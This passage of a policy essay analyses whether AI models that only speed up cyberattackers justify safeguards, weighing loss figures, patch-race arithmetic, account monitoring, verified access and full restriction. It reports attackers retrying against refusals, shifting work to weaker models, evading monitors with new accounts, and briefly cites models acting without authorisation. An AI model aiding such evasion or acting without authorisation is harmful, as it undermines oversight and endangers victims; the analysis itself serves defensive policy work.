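| No restriction | 5 times | 50% | 2.5 times |
| Restriction for everyone | 4 times | 90% | 3.6 times |
| Access for verified defenders only | 4 times | 50% | 2 times |

Restricting everyone leads to the largest number of successful attacks. The last row suggests that restrictions are a problem only when they are indiscriminate, but it assumes that every defender who needs the model can get verified. A small clinic with no security staff probably wouldn't apply for verification.

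Developers can also address productivity without including it in their capability thresholds. OpenAI reserves its framework for severe harm, but a footnote adds that its wider safety measures cover many risks below that level.

OpenAI has already moved one such risk, persuasion, outside its framework. Under the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model rated Medium for persuasion could help typical scammers much as "hiring a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce" would. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in 2025 because the risks did not meet its criteria for severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would handle them through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models.

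### How far cybercrime is from $200 billion

OpenAI has not changed the financial part of its definition of severe harm since 2023. If "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, comparing that amount with recorded losses shows how much more crime a model would have to cause to meet the definition.

According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, victims reported $20.877 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025.

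**$200 billion ÷ $20.877 billion = about 9.6**

Reported losses would have to reach 9.6 times their 2025 level for the annual total to reach $200 billion and count as severe. They would have to reach 10.6 times the 2025 level for a model to add $200 billion by itself. Losses rose by 26% in 2025, and at that rate the annual total would take almost ten years to pass $200 billion.

Reported losses are incomplete, however. CyberScoop notes that the FBI counts only incidents that people report to it, and an unknown number of victims never do. The gap is especially clear for ransomware, with only $32 million in reported losses from about 3,600 complaints. The FBI calls this figure "artificially low" because it normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and outside repair work, and some victims give no amount.

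Two other estimates are meant to correct for unreported losses. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) adjusts 2024 FBI data using research on under-reporting. The other estimate comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, and appears in PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. It covers all consumer fraud, including offline fraud.

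| Measure of annual losses | Amount | Multiple needed to reach $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-enabled fraud reported to the FBI, 2025 | $17.7 billion | 11.3 |
| All internet crime reported to the FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | 9.6 |
| Consumer Federation of America's estimate for scams | At least $119 billion | At most 1.7 |
| FTC's highest estimate for consumer fraud, 2024 | $195.9 billion | 1.02 |

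Depending on the row, losses would have to increase more than tenfold or by only 2%. The corrections are also rough. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) puts reported fraud losses among people aged 60 and over at $2.4 billion in 2024 and estimates the true cost at $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method. A developer could reach almost any conclusion by choosing which estimate to use.

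Most of the reported losses also have little to do with hacking. Fraud accounts for 85% of them, and the largest source is cryptocurrency investment scams, at $7.2 billion. The FBI attributes these scams largely to organised gangs in Southeast Asia that force victims of human trafficking to run them. The gangs are probably limited by labour, so a model that wrote the messages could increase their output without teaching them anything. OpenAI's cyber threshold may not cover this, and OpenAI no longer has a persuasion category.

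The FBI linked AI to about 22,000 complaints and $893 million in losses, roughly 4% of the total. This is probably an undercount, because victims often cannot tell whether AI was involved.

Even a $200 billion total might not meet OpenAI's other requirement, that severe harm be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. Victims can sometimes get stolen money back. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that an FBI team tried to stop more than $1.1 billion in attempted theft and froze $679 million. But the frozen amount equals only about 3% of all reported losses, so most victims may have no remedy. OpenAI does not explain whether a remedy has to work for most victims or only has to exist.

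Thousands of deaths would also count as severe harm, and they would meet the requirement more easily because they are irreversible. But causing that many deaths through scale alone would take an enormous number of attacks. If one in ten ransomware attacks on hospitals led to a death (an invented rate), criminals would need 20,000 attacks to kill 2,000 people, which is more than five times the number of ransomware complaints from all sectors in 2025.

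OpenAI uses these criteria to choose which dangers to track, not to rate models, so they do not prevent it from rating a model High for making attackers more productive. But they make it hard to justify that rating by pointing to ordinary fraud. OpenAI also notes that its legal compliance framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so a model could meet one definition but not the other.

### Whether to add up small harms

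The calculation above also assumes that thousands of separate crimes can be added together, a question the Frontier Model Forum has left open. The Forum's standard for economic harm is tens of billions of dollars, about a tenth of OpenAI's. Losses reported to the FBI already exceed $20 billion, so a doubling might count as severe under the Forum's standard but would fall far short of OpenAI's.

The argument for adding up separate losses is that a million thefts of $1,000 cost their victims as much as one theft of $1 billion. A family that loses its savings is no better off because the thief robbed other families separately. Anyone who judges a model by its expected harm is already adding up these losses.

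But adding up losses can miss some effects of concentrated harm. An attack that shuts down a power grid also stops hospitals, water pumps and payments, and can overwhelm the people who would normally help, while a million small thefts leave these services working. OpenAI also gives no period over which to count losses, so there is no clear point at which to stop adding. At the 2025 rate, reported losses would pass $200 billion in less than ten years even if no new model appeared.

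A better rule might be to add together the harms that happen before anyone can respond. If criminals use one exploit to rob 10,000 companies in a week, it makes little sense to treat the robberies as unrelated events. Banks and police would have time to change what they do if the criminals stole the same amount over two years.

If an effective response takes three months, a developer would compare $200 billion with the losses from one quarter, which were about $5.2 billion in 2025 on the FBI's figures. Quarterly losses would have to increase 38-fold to reach $200 billion, or fourfold on the FTC's highest estimate. Ordinary online crime therefore falls short of OpenAI's definition on either estimate, but a fast automated campaign might meet it.

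### When more of the same becomes severe

Productivity gains alone could justify safeguards even if most attacks are small thefts, because a familiar kind of attack occasionally does far more damage than usual, and more attacks mean more chances of this. If one serious operation in 10,000 spread out of control and caused a catastrophe, 500 operations a year would give about a 5% annual chance of a catastrophe. With 2,500 operations, the chance would be about 22%, even though no attacker had learned anything new.

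This argument fits OpenAI's High level, which concerns existing routes to severe harm. The argument's weakness is that its figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of how often a routine attack becomes a disaster. If catastrophes come almost entirely from a few state operations with unusual aims, multiplying routine ransomware attacks would barely change the risk.

Speed also matters because attackers and defenders race each other. When a company releases a fix for a flaw, attackers can study it to learn how to exploit systems that do not have it yet. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that models can enable attacks at "unprecedented speed and scale". But installing a fix often involves work that a model cannot do. An organisation may have to test the fix, wait for a night when it can switch off its systems, or replace equipment that no longer receives updates.

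A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 organisations install a fix at an even rate over T days, and attackers need t days to build an exploit. When the exploit is ready, a share (T − t)/T of the organisations remain exposed. That number then falls evenly to zero over the remaining T − t days, so the total exposure is:

**exposure = 1,000 × (T − t)² / 2T organisation-days**

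| Days to build the exploit | Days until everyone has the fix | Exposure in organisation-days |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 | 3,750 |
| 3 | 30 | 12,150 |
| 3 | 15 | 4,800 |
| 3 | 12.8 | About 3,750 |

A model that made exploit-writing five times faster would more than triple the exposure. Defenders who then worked twice as fast would still be worse off than before. They would have to finish in under 13 days instead of 30 to return to the original exposure.

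The example understates defenders' advantages. They can also use models to find flaws before attackers do, and a company that runs its software on its own servers can fix it for every customer at once. Faster exploit-writing is therefore most dangerous when the software runs on equipment that many owners have to update themselves. In that setting, productivity-only uplift is a good reason for safeguards.

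### OpenAI's former Medium level

OpenAI once had a risk level for this kind of uplift. Under its 2023 framework, a model reached Medium in cybersecurity if it made operators more productive by some efficiency threshold, "e.g. >2x time saved", on key tasks such as turning a known flaw into an attack or avoiding detection. The company reasoned that attacking is a scarce skill, learned mostly from experience, so a model that sped up a professional would improve the "quality or quantity of attacks".

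OpenAI could release any model that scored Medium or lower with its safeguards in place. It took a similar approach in biology, where Medium covered help for existing experts with known weapons. It considered this risk limited because such people already had expertise and a reputation, presumably one they would not want to lose.

The twofold saving was only an example, and OpenAI called all its levels speculative. The saving also applied to individual tasks, not whole operations. If a model doubled an attacker's speed on tasks that took up 40% of the working day, output would rise by 25% under the speed-up formula, so a model could have reached Medium with little effect on the number of attacks.

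In version 2, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they were "not operationally involved" in its work. This is reasonable, since a company can easily do without a level that changes none of its decisions. But outsiders could have used the old levels to learn that a model was speeding up attackers before it became dangerous enough to restrict. OpenAI gave a similar reason for having the levels in 2023, writing that monitoring gradations of risk would help it get ahead of growing threats.

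In 2023, OpenAI rated a model High if it could develop valuable exploits against hardened targets or carry out an operation by itself from a detailed strategy. OpenAI now also rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling such operations in some other way. A very large productivity gain that would once have been rated Medium might therefore be High, while a moderate gain no longer falls under any level.

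### AI research, where speed itself is the concern

OpenAI and Anthropic do use productivity as a threshold in another area, AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's current framework, a model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It can reach Critical by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

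Anthropic's threshold concerns compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. After readers found the wording unclear, the company explained in April 2026 that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

If half the time needed for progress is spent on experiments that computers cannot speed up, doubling the speed of everything else speeds up progress by only a third. Anthropic therefore measures the result of the faster work rather than the time saved. A cyber threshold could do the same by counting completed attacks instead of hours saved on each task.

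Companies treat faster AI development as dangerous because their ability to oversee new systems may not keep up. OpenAI fears that risks could emerge faster than it can identify and reduce them. This problem is fairly similar to attackers exploiting flaws faster than defenders can fix them, and the similarity weakens the claim that productivity gains can never justify safeguards.

AI research is easier to study than criminal activity because a company can observe its own researchers. Even so, when Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its AI research threshold, it said that ruling out the threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessment than it would like.

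OpenAI's guidelines also call for only a limited response to faster research at first. At the High threshold for self-improvement, they require strong security controls but not safeguards against misuse, and they call for halting further development only at Critical. This approach would not justify restricting every user of a model just because it speeds up research.

### How large a gain should count

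The precedents suggest that faster work alone should trigger safeguards only under some conditions. To decide, a developer needs to know how many more operations attackers can complete, what work people still have to do, and whether defenders can keep up.

Under the speed-up formula, the last few hours of human work limit output most. Cutting human work from five hours in every 100 to one raises the maximum increase in output from 20 times to 100 times. A model that takes over the last few tedious tasks could therefore add more attacks than an earlier model that did most of the technical work. Developers could easily miss this if they judge each model by how impressive its new skills are.

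The condition should apply to the whole operation, including choosing targets and selling stolen data, so a model that can break into a network unaided does not necessarily meet it.

The most relevant condition is whether defenders can keep up. It is also the hardest to test, because it depends on thousands of organisations the developer does not control. A developer could still measure the two times in the calculation above for a sample of recent flaws. If exploits appeared much sooner after a new model's release while organisations installed fixes no faster, that would be a good reason to tighten safeguards. This evidence would arrive only after release, so the developer would also need a forecast.

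A moderate gain that still leaves people much of the work seems too weak a reason to restrict a model, because defenders and ordinary programmers would lose the same help, but it could justify closer monitoring. If a model let attackers complete several times as many operations, or if there were evidence that they were outpacing fixes, that would justify limiting who can use the relevant abilities.

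### Monitoring, verified access and full restriction

Account monitoring is well suited to productivity-only uplift because large operations leave many traces. OpenAI says it aims to catch malicious users before they cause an "unacceptable scale of harm", which is a limit on volume. It also makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of noticing each attack, and staff take two days to close an account. On average, the first alert comes on the twentieth attack. An attacker who makes one attack a day completes about 22 before losing the account, while one who makes five a day completes about 30. Working five times as fast therefore yields only about a third more attacks per account. This limit disappears if the attacker can immediately open another account, so monitoring works best when the company also checks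 who its customers are.

Monitoring also burdens legitimate users. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, and a monitor flags 90% of malicious users but also 1% of legitimate ones, about 99% of the people it flags will have done nothing wrong. These rates are invented, but the same problem arises with any rare crime. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks that do not appear to involve cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but the task stops for customers who connect their own software to the model. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

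Verified access reduces the burden on defenders by giving them capabilities that an AI company withholds from everyone else. OpenAI announced plans for such a scheme in December 2025. For Astra, it first gave a small group of testers advanced cyber access and planned to expand that access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it intended in the long run.

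Verification may not remove much of that friction. In the Claude Opus 5.5 test described earlier, the safeguards for verified defenders still blocked most attempts. Those attempts were attacks, however, so the test does not show how often the safeguards refuse defenders' ordinary work. Neither OpenAI's warnings nor that test shows how many hours legitimate users lose. Developers could measure the lost time by asking a sample of verified professionals to complete normal tasks with and without the safeguards.

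The safeguards seem to stop more misuse than they used to. When testers tried to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Persistent attackers can try again, so their overall chance of success is probably higher than 8.5%.

Fully restricting a model prevents the most misuse but also denies almost everyone its defensive benefits. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because of its cyber ability. No cyber threshold required this, since the company had removed cyber capabilities from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still take measures the policy did not require, such as pausing development.

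A company that voluntarily restricts a model can also choose to lift the restriction. The Mythos case is also only weak evidence about productivity, because Anthropic was responding to more than faster work. The model could complete a simulated network attack that no earlier model had finished.

OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and that its stricter requirements slowed releases. It was responding partly to the danger that models might act without authorisation, which is a better reason to hold a model back completely than the possibility that it would save attackers a modest amount of time.

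### When other models offer the same help

A restriction achieves less if attackers can get similar help elsewhere. OpenAI expects that cyber misuse may be possible with any frontier model, and the operator with 12 agents moved some work to weaker models after commercial ones refused. Productivity gains are particularly easy to replace, because a skilled attacker can make do with a somewhat worse assistant.

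But a worse assistant usually saves less time. In the earlier example, experts carry out 400 successful cyberattacks a year. If a new model would multiply this by five and the best unrestricted alternative would multiply it by three, restricting the new model prevents 800 attacks a year. If an open model catches up after four months, roughly the gap that AISI found on its shorter tests, the restriction prevents about 267 attacks in total.

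Whether 267 attacks justify restricting the model depends on what defenders do in those four months. If they have early access and use it to fix many of the flaws attackers would have exploited, the benefit continues after the open model arrives. If nobody outside the company can use the model, defenders gain much less from the delay. The argument about rivals is therefore a good objection to a long restriction on everyone, but a poor one to a short period of verified access.

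OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, described in the first section, deals with competition between companies. To use it, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival's system lacks comparable protection, and must share information to show that its own safeguards remain stronger. The clause is therefore narrower than Fortune's description of the 2025 change, which said OpenAI could consider releasing a model with Critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

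The clause applies only to High or Critical capability, so it offers no guidance on moderate productivity gains. For larger gains, the requirement that a change "not meaningfully increase the overall risk" is harder to meet than it may appear. A second, equally capable model does not double an attacker's speed, but its availability can lower prices and give a banned attacker somewhere else to go. Monitoring limited the fast attacker in the example above only because the attacker could not replace a lost account. Each company that relaxes its safeguards makes replacement easier, even when its model can do nothing that rival models cannot.
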